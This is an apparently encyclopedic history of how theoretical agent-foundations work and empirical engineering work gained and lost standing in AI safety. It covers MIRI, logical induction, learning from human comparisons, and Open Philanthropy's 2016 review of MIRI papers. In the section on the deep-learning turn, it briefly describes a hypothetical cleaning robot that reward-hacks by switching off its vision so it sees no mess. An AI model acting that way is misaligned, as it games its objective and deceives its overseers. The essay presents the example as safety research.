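# The changing prestige of theory and engineering in AI safety

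## Theoretical and engineering work, and how their standing can be judged

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Alignment is the branch concerned with making AI systems pursue what people want them to. Some researchers use mathematics and philosophy to ask what a rational agent is and how it should reason. Others train neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most of today's AI, and run experiments on them. The prestige of each kind of work is the respect and deference the community gives it. Prestige is separate from how many jobs the work offers and how useful it turns out to be, though people often talk as if the three went together.

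Much of the early work came from one small organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and it took its current name in 2013. In 2016 MIRI described its purpose to prospective donors as technical research to make sure that smarter-than-human AI has a good effect on the world. Yudkowsky also started LessWrong, a web forum for essays on clear thinking, in 2009, and it became a main venue for public argument about alignment. The field gained donors, conferences and recruits from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out, by evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them came to see risks from AI as among their top priorities.

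### Logical induction

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what rational agents are and how they could reason, decide and stay aligned. Its researchers mostly don't experiment on existing AI systems. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* argues that nobody yet knows how dangerous AI systems will work, so it makes sense to first develop the basic concepts and theory that their engineers will need. MIRI later called such work deconfusion, meaning research intended to make it possible to think about a topic without talking nonsense.

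The best-known result of this kind addresses a gap in probability theory. Ordinary probability theory works well for a coin that nobody has looked at yet, but poorly for the question of whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, where only the time to calculate the answer is missing. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, since a true claim follows from anything. A perfect probabilistic reasoner therefore has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation.

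*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced the perfect reasoner with a market. Every mathematical sentence has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. A slow theorem-prover produces proofs day by day. Traders are programs that look at the prices and bet against them. They must run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps they take by day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

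Many theorems follow from that one condition, and many of the proofs suppose that the reasoner has a flaw, then construct a trader who gets rich by exploiting it. For example, suppose the reasoner's probability for a sentence never settles, so that the price keeps falling below p − ε and rising above p + ε forever. A trader can repeatedly buy low and sell high, making at least 2ε per share each time, though it must cap its holdings so that its stakes don't outgrow its profits. No logical inductor can be exploited this way, so its probabilities must converge. By a similar argument, it eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit of pi is a 7" for large n, provided that no quick method predicts the digits.

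Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a reasoner can exist by constructing one. Each day an imaginary trading firm pools a growing collection of traders, and a market-maker looks for prices at which the whole pool can gain almost nothing. Those prices always exist because the traders' orders must change without sudden jumps as prices move.

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair describes his daily work as reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking hard, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. He says he has never felt the need to run an experiment. The powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet, and he thinks the answers already lie in what people know, as the truth of a conjecture lies in the axioms. Garrabrant's route to logical induction fits this description. MIRI had formalised two things that a good reasoner should do: recognise patterns in what is provable,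 and recognise statistical patterns such as the apparent randomness of pi's digits. Each was easy enough to achieve alone, but the simple methods for each conflicted, and Garrabrant arrived at logical induction by trying to achieve both at once.

Success is harder to define because, as Garrabrant and colleagues concede, nobody knows what would count as a satisfactory solution to the problem. They therefore list properties that a good reasoner should have and prove that their algorithm has many of them. The list does not include practical usefulness. They call the algorithm "ultimately impractical", with an abysmal running time, but hope that it will guide practical methods later. They hope, for example, that it will help AI systems infer what people want from what they do. Such a system should not conclude that a person who makes a losing chess move wanted to lose, so it needs a model of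 someone who has not thought everything through.

Anyone trained in logic and willing to read a very long paper can check the proofs, and MIRI asked readers to email in the mistakes. Outsiders took the work seriously. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it "a major 130-page paper" in *Stuff That's Happened*, and *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes it as the "crown jewel" of its literature. But this praise is for the logic, and there is no proof to check for whether the work brings safe AI any closer. Very few people have both the mathematics and the views about AI to offer an informed opinion on that question.

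### Learning from human comparisons

Empirical alignment research trains, tests or inspects actual machine-learning systems. One example is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Somebody usually has to write the formula for the reward, and for many tasks, such as doing a backflip, nobody knows how. The team had the program learn the formula from people's choices instead.

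Three processes run side by side. The program controls a simulated robot or plays an Atari video game, and adjusts its behaviour to raise its predicted reward. A person watches two clips of that behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A separate neural network, the reward predictor, then adjusts its scores to fit the choices collected so far. If R(A) is the total reward that the predictor gives to clip A, the model puts the chance that a person prefers A to B at

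P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

and training moves these chances towards the choices that people really made. Chess ratings rest on the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds that one beats the other.

Success in engineering work can often be measured. Researchers can hide a task's known reward from a program, train it on comparisons alone, and see how much of the true reward it collects. With 700 comparisons, one program came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Its results on seven Atari games were less consistent. With 5,500 human comparisons it did well on some of them, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert. Where there was no reward to compare with, the researchers judged the results by watching videos. After 900 comparisons, which the researchers supplied themselves in less than an hour, a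 simulated one-legged robot did repeated backflips and landed upright.

The daily work behind such results is mostly building things, running them and finding out why they went wrong. The team noticed that ending an episode when the robot falls over reveals the task, so they removed these early endings. They switched off parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. One robot's learning curve was uneven because a contractor had not kept to the labelling schedule.

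Other people can check this work by reproducing it. Matthew Rahtz did so as a side project to improve his machine-learning skills, which he describes in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). Using code he made public, he trained one agent to play Pong from preferences generated by a program, and another to keep level with other cars in a racing game from preferences given by a person. The work was slow because training runs take hours, and Rahtz warned that the results are unstable enough that runs may need repeating. Still, he could do it with a computer and persistence, without anyone's permission or endorsement.

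This difference in who can check the work is real but easy to overstate. A successful rerun shows that the method works on Pong, but it can't show whether the method would control a far more capable system. On that question, the experimenter relies on judgement about as heavily as the theorist does.

### The deep-learning turn

From about 2016, safety researchers focused on making neural networks safe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early landmark of this turn to deep learning, presented five problems as ready for experiments and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is faster (a side effect), or switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It might throw away somebody's belongings because it cannot keep asking whose they are (scalable oversight), or try out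 a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration). Habits that it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, chose their example deliberately. They argued that one can discuss accidents productively without bringing in superintelligence, and that bringing it in invites loose speculation. They placed MIRI's work at "a more philosophical level" and contrasted it with their own interest in experiments. For each problem they proposed experiments, such as building a speech recogniser that can detect when noise or an unfamiliar accent has made its transcript unreliable. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still treats their list of problems as a commonly cited taxonomy, but compares three of the problems with real cases to find what the taxonomy leaves out.

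MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced in July that about half of the institute's research time would go to a new agenda on machine-learning systems. According to a note MIRI added that month to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), it renamed its older agenda "agent foundations" partly to distinguish it from the new one.

Paul Christiano, who had co-written the cleaning-robot paper and would later lead the work on human comparisons, made the fullest argument for the turn in November 2016. He asked what would happen if people built "prosaic AGI", a machine that can replicate human behaviour by scaling up known techniques such as deep learning, without any new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10%. No method for making such a machine act on human wishes was anywhere near ready to implement, and he saw no reason to think that building one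 would supply the method. He therefore argued that the field's largest focus should be prosaic alignment, the attempt to find that method in advance.

One of the two positions Christiano argued against was that nobody can do useful alignment work before knowing what advanced AI will look like. He replied that if prosaic AGI is plausible, researchers may already know roughly what it looks like, and that the missing details matter less than people suppose. Suppose a safety method depends entirely on some unknown design choice, and the likeliest option has a 25% chance of being right. A researcher who assumes that option still gets a quarter of the value in expectation, so knowing the answer beforehand would make the work at most four times as effective. This is an average, and a researcher who assumes the wrong design may end up with very little. Christiano added that alignment work matters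 more if powerful AI comes soon, and that AI that comes soon is more likely to be prosaic.

Christiano associated MIRI with the opposing view, that aligning prosaic AI is probably infeasible and that safety first requires a much deeper understanding of intelligence. He thought nobody could justifiably be very confident about this, because calling a problem unsolvable is a claim about every solution anyone might think of. If the pessimists were right, he wanted strong evidence early, because researchers would be unable to catch up on alignment after powerful AI arrived, and the world would have to rely on coordination between developers. This seems a good reason to study whether prosaic AI can be aligned, but a weaker reason to make that question the field's largest focus, since a MIRI researcher could accept the whole argument and still think deeper theory was more promising.

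None of this was yet a call for engineers. Christiano said of the leading proposals that researchers would need some good ideas before they even knew which experiments to run. He was trained as a theorist himself. Filan (2021), introducing him in an interview, says he did a doctorate in learning theory and then went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team for aligning language models. Garrabrant and colleagues cite his earlier work on logical uncertainty. In his 2026 history of the field, *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo treats Christiano's writings as the main arguments behind what he calls a "partial paradigm shift". The change of subject from ideal agents to neural networks was therefore distinct from any change in which skills people admired, though it may have made such a change more likely.

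### Signs of prestige

The evidence for the standing of theoretical and engineering work is indirect. It consists of whom organisations try to attract, how high they say their hiring bar is, whose opinion settles arguments, where money goes, and what experienced people tell newcomers to study. These signs are all informative, but any of them can mislead.

Courting people is ambiguous evidence of esteem for their work, because organisations also court people they are short of. The organisers of Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference, gave MIRI's Andrew Critch a slot in 2016 for *Logical induction progress in AI alignment*, a highly technical subject for a general audience, which suggests esteem. But a laboratory that cannot find people to run its computing cluster will also pursue them hard, without thinking any better of them. A stated hiring bar is ambiguous too. An employer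 that says "We take only the very best" may revere the work, have only two vacancies, or like to think of itself as elite. The standard an organisation applies to the people it actually hires is better evidence.

Deference is a more direct sign of standing. *Thoughts on the Feasibility of Prosaic AGI Alignment?* describes holding MIRI "in very high regard" and being troubled that MIRI thinks the available proposals almost certain to fail. The post links to a 2020 survey of such proposals, so at least one person was still deferring to the theorists well into the age of large neural networks. However, one post cannot represent a community, and politeness makes deference hard to judge. A commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, for example, thanked the institute and said he had enjoyed the paper, but doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before building capable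 machines.

Money is the easiest sign of standing to count, but perhaps also the easiest to misread. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, gave MIRI half a million dollars for one year (MIRI 2016). Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, reports that the funder had also sent some of MIRI's papers to twelve anonymous reviewers, whose opinions cannot be inferred from the size of the grant. Salaries are even weaker evidence, because people who can train large neural networks have offers from the whole technology industry, and a safety organisation has to match those offers whether or not anybody there admires engineers.

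Rahtz took on his project after seeing several recommendations to reproduce papers as a way of getting better at machine learning. People may give newcomers this advice because they admire the skill. They may also give it because a beginner can follow it alone, see whether it worked and show the result to an employer. Advice to come up with a new idea about rational agency has none of these practical advantages.

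Demand for engineers can rise even if respect for them does not. In AI laboratories, a research scientist usually chooses the questions, and a research engineer builds and runs the software and experiments that answer them. A laboratory could hire ten engineers for every scientist, pay them well, and still let the scientists decide what is worth doing. Showing that engineers' standing rose would require evidence beyond job vacancies, such as engineers choosing research directions or theorists feeling that they had to justify the absence of experiments.

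The discussion under Altair's essay contains some evidence of that last kind, since a critic there asks why anyone should give such work "any money or status". But the critic says he is an outsider who does no AI safety work, and Altair was defending his own occupation. Most of the testimony comes from people with a stake in the matter. MIRI called logical induction a major breakthrough before it had published the paper, and promoted the paper during a fundraiser. Ngo used to work at OpenAI and now favours agent foundations. Such people can be right, and they often know the most, but their accounts of who was respected deserve more trust when those accounts go against their interests.

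The usual account is that theory ranked highest in the early 2010s, when everyone hoped to find a brilliant mathematician, and that engineers rose in prestige from about 2018. This may be true. It would be false if theory had only ever ranked highest around MIRI, or if people kept deferring to whoever set the research questions even as engineers became scarce and expensive to hire. The date is also open to doubt, because by the summer of 2016 MIRI had already promised to spend half its research time on machine learning.

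## The Singularity Institute's search for mathematicians, 2012 to 2015

In June 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute in its last months under that name, published *Building toward a Friendly AI team* on LessWrong. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are reliably good for people, and Muehlhauser wanted the institute to work towards hosting a team that could build one. He did not think it obvious that such a team was humanity's best chance, but he argued that preparing for one would help the institute whatever it ended up doing, because it would have to become better run and attract exceptional people.

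Muehlhauser called these people "superhero mathematicians". Intelligence came first on his list, especially in mathematics, "probably at the IMO medal-winning level". The IMO, or International Mathematical Olympiad, is a yearly contest for secondary-school pupils from about a hundred countries. He wanted this level of ability because he expected the team to need a lot of new mathematics. The recruits also had to be altruistic, trustworthy, hard-working, unusually rational, and so committed to reducing the risk from AI that no hedge fund could tempt them to leave and take their dangerous knowledge with them.

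Muehlhauser explained that these recruits would work mostly on the architecture of an AI, which is why he worried about leaks, and less on what he called "Friendliness theory". His post is strong evidence that the institute prized mathematical ability, but weaker evidence that it ranked theorising above building, since he wanted the same people to do both.

He suspected that almost no one on Earth met every criterion, so the institute would have to create such people. He began with mathematical ability because he thought it was more "fixed" than the other qualities. The institute would find people who had it, train them in AI risk and rationality, and concentrate on the few who became deeply committed. From those it would pick the most altruistic, trustworthy and determined, try them out for three months, and keep the best.

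Selecting for mathematical ability first and teaching the rest later makes sense if training can't improve that ability much, but Muehlhauser gave no evidence that it can't. If it can, the plan rejects people whom training might have brought up to standard. The plan also leaves few candidates. One commenter estimated that the olympiad would supply fewer than 500 a year. If one in twenty of them became deeply committed, and one in five of those had the right character, the institute would have about five people a year to try out.

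In a companion post, *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, Muehlhauser proposed going to the olympiad, building a database of conversations to have with promising young people, and making sure that each of them always had a "next person" to talk to. He also wanted to present the open problems of Friendly AI in a way that would make even people who didn't care about AI risk want to work on them. His list of events included TopCoder's high-school programming contest, so excellent young programmers could also be recruited.

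### Objections from LessWrong readers

One reader of the 2012 post asked, "What is with you guys and the math olympiad?" The reader had won a medal in an international science contest after nearly missing the deadline for the first round, and now found the questions easy. Two former teammates were studying medicine "to make money". The reader concluded that contests find bright people but miss the many who never enter, and that success in them is no evidence of altruism. Other readers added that tutors and ambitious parents push pupils through these contests, that practice with familiar types of problem can outweigh talent, and that research requires years of different training. One quoted a winner of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, who had compared contests to spelling bees.

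Muehlhauser replied that he had meant a level of ability, and that medals were only one way of showing it. Another defender asked what predicted raw ability better than the olympiad, the Putnam (a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada) or a high score at an early age on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test. Somebody suggested original research, but few teenagers have done any, and an adviser may have planned their project so carefully that nobody can tell how much of the work was their own. A critic pointed out that recruits this young would need another five to ten years before they could do basic research. The reply was that the institute could use those years to interest them in rationality and in existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its whole future.

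One reader guessed that the institute liked olympiads because Christiano, then a research associate there, had a silver medal. Somebody at the institute replied, "No, we were IMO fetishists before we met Paul." Another commenter, who must be Christiano because he took up the remark in the first person, called himself "a very marginal IMO medalist". He pointed out that most people at the level in question have no medal, while some medallists fall below it. He thought the institute used the phrase instead of something like "top 0.01%" partly to avoid precision and partly because it "reflects well on the current state of affairs", a polite way of saying that it flattered the people already there. He was one of them, so his admission deserves more weight than a critic's would.

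Christiano still defended contests. He thought that, before research careers begin, they gave fewer false positives than almost any other outward sign of general intelligence. He and his fellow instructors had relied on them heavily to choose pupils for SPARC, a summer camp that introduced mathematically gifted teenagers to ideas about rationality. They did so partly for the practical reason that they knew the contest community and had credibility in it.

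A different objection concerned philosophy. The plan seemed to be for one philosophically minded person like Yudkowsky to work with a team of mathematicians. A commenter asked how the others would catch his mistakes, and thought the institute should not build the team at all if it could not find a second such person. Another reader said that insiders came close to equating elite mathematics with philosophical ability. Someone replied that studying mathematics and science improves a philosopher who already has the talent, but that a person without it will just become a mathematician or scientist. If so, an olympiad was a poor place to look for someone who would notice that the team had misconceived its problem. Muehlhauser himself had listed philosophical confusion among the dangers.

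The harshest critics said that the institute's core staff had no interesting mathematical accomplishments, and that they praised elite mathematics to impress people who could not judge it. One compared them to beginners with an idea for an online game who think they need only find some brilliant programmers to make it. Another reader answered that the whole purpose of the post was to attract people who had the abilities the staff lacked. This is fair, although somebody still has to choose the recruits' problems and assess their work. If the critics were right about the staff, the people who ranked mathematics highest, apart from Christiano, mostly admired a skill they lacked.

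The longest dispute resembled later arguments between theorists and engineers. A commenter argued that a Friendly AI, if anyone ever makes one, will be an invention, and that mathematicians are rarely inventors. The commenter gave the example of the Wright brothers, whose most powerful tool was their wind tunnel, and also claimed that studying formal mathematics makes people less likely to invent things, because it uses up mental capacity that their rivals devote to technology. When someone offered Turing and von Neumann as counterexamples, the commenter replied that an engineer, Tommy Flowers, had designed the British wartime computer Colossus, and that Konrad Zuse had built the Z3 in Germany probably without having heard of Turing.

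Defenders of the mathematicians pointed to public-key cryptography, which came out of pure mathematics and lets strangers exchange secret messages. They argued that a team with no mathematicians might not recognise such a result when it needed one. The critic thought this unlikely, since mathematicians publish their work and inventors can read it. The best reply was that inventors can only read mathematics that already exists, whereas the institute was in a hurry and had to develop its own. A few famous inventors can't establish a general rule about mathematicians, but the defence relied on the claim that Friendly AI needed new mathematics, and nobody in the thread gave much reason to believe it. One reader suspected that existing mathematics might be enough, and that a generalist who knew a little of many branches would be more useful.

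### The conversation of October 2013

By autumn 2013 the institute had become MIRI and had turned to technical research. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, arranged a meeting with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky to find out why. He brought Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in machine learning, and Dario Amodei, a scientist who later co-founded the AI laboratory Anthropic. Both would co-write the 2016 paper about the office-cleaning robot. According to the transcript in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky began by admitting that he, Steinhardt and Amodei often told each other MIRI's strategy was bad without really knowing what it was.

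Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI would have to. It would gather people who could map out the theoretical problems, find the money to pay them, and hold research workshops. A workshop in November 2012 had already led to a result on probability and logic that Christiano was writing up for a journal and had just presented at Harvard. Yudkowsky wanted a community of people who would do the research themselves. He did not expect to make a careless AI project's machine safe by handing over such results thirty years later.

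The main reason, he said, was that developers have to design for safety from the ground up. He knew of no technique that could turn a powerful machine "built of arbitrary stuff" into a Friendly one. Muehlhauser compared the problem to autopilot software, whose designers need guarantees about its behaviour and so choose a different architecture from the one they would use if they only wanted something that worked. He thought the easiest route to powerful AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". A kluge is a clumsy assembly of parts that happens to do the job. If safe AI needs a different design altogether, skill at building kluges does little to qualify someone to work on it.

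Amodei asked how much of a Friendly AI had to meet Yudkowsky's safety standards. He imagined Google using opaque statistical methods to develop a visual system about as good as a human's, then selling it to robot makers, and asked whether Yudkowsky would refuse to include it. Yudkowsky was "basically happy" to include it if the learning algorithm was well understood and the system only formed beliefs about the world and chose no actions. He was afraid of learned machinery that sets policy, and most of all of machinery that decides how the AI rewrites itself, because an error there could permanently distort the AI's purpose.

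This conceded a good deal to Amodei. Yudkowsky wanted the greatest rigour in the overall design and in the parts that govern action and self-modification, and accepted less in the rest. But he still insisted on starting with a Friendly design, because the designer would then know which parts could safely be loose. Components of a large, loosely built system may be salvageable, but a Friendly design probably can't be fitted on top of it.

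Steinhardt pressed Yudkowsky on whether statistical tests could provide the assurance he wanted. Yudkowsky trusted statistical guarantees for exactly what they cover. If every draw from a barrel is independent and has the same chance of being bad, he said, then after 1,000 good draws he would trust the next one to have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of being bad. (Laplace's rule of succession, which begins by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, puts it at 1 in 1,002.) But a superintelligence acting in the world would differ from the simulations used to test it, because it would meet new circumstances, its own power would change things that nobody could vary beforehand, and it might have altered its own code. Yudkowsky did not believe that testing alone could make anyone even 90% sure that such a system would work.

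Muehlhauser offered a Mars probe as a comparison, because its engineers test some parts, prove properties of others, and add spare hardware in case a cosmic ray strikes. Steinhardt disliked the analogy. He said that "Space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff," and that a method that relies on a restricted environment might not carry over to a complicated one. He agreed that a superintelligence would need far more work than a probe, but denied that all the extra work had to be formal proof. He also doubted that a system that blindly repeated whatever had worked 10,000 times before would be clever enough to be dangerous, since it would hardly function without other checks. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had produced working human brains in much that way.

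The skills the field needs most depend largely on who was right. It needs people who can invent mathematics if safety requires a new architecture with proofs about its crucial parts, but people who can train and test learned systems if researchers can add safety to those systems and test it. Steinhardt thought it was a matter of degree. The more technical safety work researchers do, the later in a system's development they can add safety. Building it in from the start takes the least technical work but requires persuading developers to start over. He was therefore unsure that mathematicians had the best skills for the problem. Muehlhauser's guess about the easiest route to powerful AI has held up well, but this does not refute Yudkowsky, whose claim was about which systems anyone could make safe.

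### Why theory ranked high

The belief in safety from the ground up was therefore a reason people gave at the time. Muehlhauser gave others in the same conversation, and some had little to do with how to make AI safe. He said technical work seemed to attract "higher-g thinkers" more easily than strategy research did. Strategy research is the study of how AI is likely to develop and what people should do about it. The g stands for the general factor of intelligence, a statistical factor psychologists use to summarise the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

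Muehlhauser wanted "literally the smartest people in the world" to solve the technical problems and think about strategy. He was already inviting workshop participants to join a reading group on the draft of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about strategy. The technical problems were partly a way to attract such people, as the list of open problems had been in 2012. Some of theory's prestige therefore came from the kind of people who enjoyed it, whether or not it was the most useful work for them to do.

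Steinhardt called this emphasis on intelligence oversimplified, because people have different relevant skills. An excellent young mathematician is a good choice for almost any hard problem, even a non-mathematical one, if general ability matters most, but may be a beginner at the work if particular skills matter more. Muehlhauser was comparing technical research with strategy, so his remark does not show that MIRI thought theorists were cleverer than engineers.

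He also said that technical research got much more traction with academia, which the institute needed. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a LessWrong post from the institute's earlier years, a graduate student in pure mathematics wrote that most of the smart people he had met who knew of Yudkowsky did not find Yudkowsky's claims credible. The student believed that hearing of Yudkowsky had made them less inclined to think about existential risk. A theorem avoids some of this difficulty because an academic logician can check it without first accepting its author's views about existential risk.

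Muehlhauser's remaining reasons were more practical. He expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to design a Friendly AI, such as how many designs close to a good one would be disastrous. MIRI could also leave its older activities to other groups, including the Center for Applied Rationality, which the institute was spinning off in 2012 to take over its rationality training. An organisation can specialise in this way without thinking its speciality is the noblest.

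Theory may also have ranked high because nobody could test it. Without experiments to show whether an idea worked, people would have judged it by how brilliant its author seemed, and mathematicians seem very brilliant. This is a later interpretation that none of the institute's leaders offered in 2012 or 2013, though they would have been unlikely to say it about themselves. Karnofsky supplied the premise when he complained that the institute's plan amounted to "placing the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory" with no experiments to test it first, a passage that *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* reproduces. But he was arguing that the theory would be unreliable, not explaining whom people respected.

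The interpretation fits the olympiad bar, which measures people instead of results. It also fits the hostile remark that readers unable to judge someone's mathematics will assume it must be good. But there is a simpler explanation for the bar, which is that the institute wanted to recruit people so young that they had no results to judge. Employers with plenty of feedback do the same. A silver medallist from the informatics olympiad, the equivalent contest for programmers, told the 2012 thread that companies had approached him throughout his time at university, and that most were start-ups or firms in quantitative finance. A trading firm finds out very quickly whether its ideas make money, and it courts medallists anyway. (A gold medallist in mathematics said that in twenty years nobody had ever called him.)

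### Earlier ideals and other rankings

Before it looked for mathematicians, the institute wanted exceptional programmers. In about 2002 Yudkowsky wrote a guide called "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer", about working on an AI that would start small and improve itself. Readers were still complaining about the guide in the comments on *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, a 2009 invitation from his colleague Anna Salamon. One recalled that Yudkowsky had spent several pages explaining that the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough, then added that the team would probably work in Java, an ordinary commercial programming language. Yudkowsky explained that he had expected a much larger codebase and had been desperate to avoid C++.

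Yudkowsky had since changed his mind. He now said that anyone who could write an AI at all could write the code parts in C, "because AI is not a coding problem". At first, then, the most admired figure was a programmer of almost impossible talent, and mathematicians took that place as Yudkowsky's idea of the problem changed. This supports the view that the ground-up argument was more than an excuse for recruiting clever people. The old guide had also put readers off applying, and Yudkowsky told them that its standard applied to the team that would finally build the AI, not to everyone at the institute. He said that applicants who wrote to him instead of to Salamon should still mention the International Mathematical Olympiad, because it would help get his attention.

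Salamon had very different criteria. She wanted capable people who aspired to rationality and cared about existential risk. "Dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy" was one of fourteen bonus traits, and applicants did not need all of them. The others included management experience, extraversion, a legal background, and the ability to build web applications quickly and reliably. When an eighteen-year-old who had left high school early asked her what to study, she suggested mathematics, physics, programming or possibly analytic philosophy. She thought programming might be the most useful because it also earns money. Yudkowsky said that Salamon could cooperate with a much wider range of people than he could.

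The call shows that a newcomer in 2009 could get two quite different impressions of what the institute valued, depending on who answered the email. Because the call was for a general visitor programme, its breadth does not prove that everyone at the institute valued these skills equally.

Supporters did not necessarily put theory first either. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute, told GiveWell (2011) that its most important contribution "by far" was to point out the problem of Friendly AI. He admitted that he knew little about its research output. Muehlhauser said in 2013 that MIRI had spent most of its history on strategy, community-building and rationality training, and that he had turned to technical research only at the start of that year.

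Before discussing mathematicians, Muehlhauser's 2012 post gave a long list of operational tasks, including hiring a bookkeeper, improving the website, preparing slides for donors and avoiding trouble with the tax authorities. He called this work "boring" but incredibly important. The list is good evidence that the institute needed such work but weak evidence that it admired it, since Muehlhauser used the word "superhero" only for the mathematicians.

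The evidence that people held theory in high regard is therefore strongest for Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Readers of their own forum were already disputing theory's standing at length in 2012, and Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei were disputing it a year later. At the end of 2014 MIRI described a technical research agenda, which it later renamed agent foundations. A mathematician curious about its problems could then start on them without first joining a team to build a Friendly AI.

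## A funder's review of agent-foundations papers, 2016 and 2017

In May 2012, a month before Muehlhauser advertised for superhero mathematicians, Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. Karnofsky (2012) distrusted relying on theory. He wrote that even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the argument that an AI was Friendly and found no flaw, he would still put the chance of disaster on switching it on at over 90%. He preferred "tool" AI, software like Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it to a person who decides whether to take it. People could use such tools to experiment before they trusted a machine to act.

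He also complained that outsiders had no way to tell whether the institute was any good. It published little for its size, had few impressive endorsements, and had passed up chances to test itself. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or had no clear published answer.

Four years later MIRI had produced technical papers, and Karnofsky ran the Open Philanthropy Project, which could pay experts to read them. The project was a joint initiative of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, and was becoming the field's largest funder. Before deciding on a grant, it arranged the most thorough outside review that agent foundations had received.

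### Who judged what

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five noteworthy papers or results from the previous eighteen months. It preferred work by newer staff because it wanted to find out what one more recruit would add. Newer work was also less likely to involve Christiano, who had collaborated with MIRI and now advised Open Philanthropy.

One paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about software that installs a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. Gödel's theorems make this difficult, because a reasonably strong, consistent logical system cannot prove its own consistency, and so cannot establish that its own proofs are reliable. Fallenstein and Kumar built a tower of systems inside a proof-checking program. Each level can justify relying on proofs from the level below, but needs a slightly stronger assumption about how large infinite sets can be.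 The other four results concerned uncertainty about mathematical claims. The last of them was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and asked the funder to keep confidential.

Twelve people took part. Eight were outsiders: seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The other four were the funder's technical advisers: Christiano, Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, a researcher at Google Brain. Each written paper went to two advisers and at least one outsider. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at the funder, heard a presentation on logical induction and were the only people to review it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

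In an email that Soares published, the programme officer Nick Beckstead said the outside reviewers would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new and hard to achieve, and whether the work helped explain how to reason when time for deduction is limited. He asked the advisers, rather than the outside reviewers, to judge the work's effect on AI risk.

The professors assessed the quality of the theory, but nobody outside the AI safety community judged whether it would make AI safer. The four people who judged that were well qualified, but they had all co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and had already chosen a different approach. Two of them had also argued with Yudkowsky about MIRI's strategy in 2013.

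### The verdicts

The form for outside reviewers included a question about how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results. Sample answers ranged from a graduate student making comparable progress in about a month to only a few people in the field being able to do so in six months. The question therefore partly explains the reviewers' comparisons with students.

The reviewers' assessments in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) varied enormously. The reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's proof-checking paper estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and called the results an important milestone. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried their method on any program that updates itself.

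Another paper dealt with predictions whose results come in after longer and longer delays. Both reviewers thought the result minor, but their rough estimates of its difficulty differed. One thought that any competent, mathematically mature graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof, and found gaps in MIRI's published proof. One reviewer knew of no other work on unlimited delays, while the other cited a 2013 paper that already allowed them.

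A third paper, on "inductive coherence", was about giving mathematical claims probabilities that respect the logical relations between them. One professor found it clear and apparently correct but not very interesting, partly because its algorithm runs in doubly exponential time, which is hopelessly slow. The professor had also glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and called the researchers "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities".

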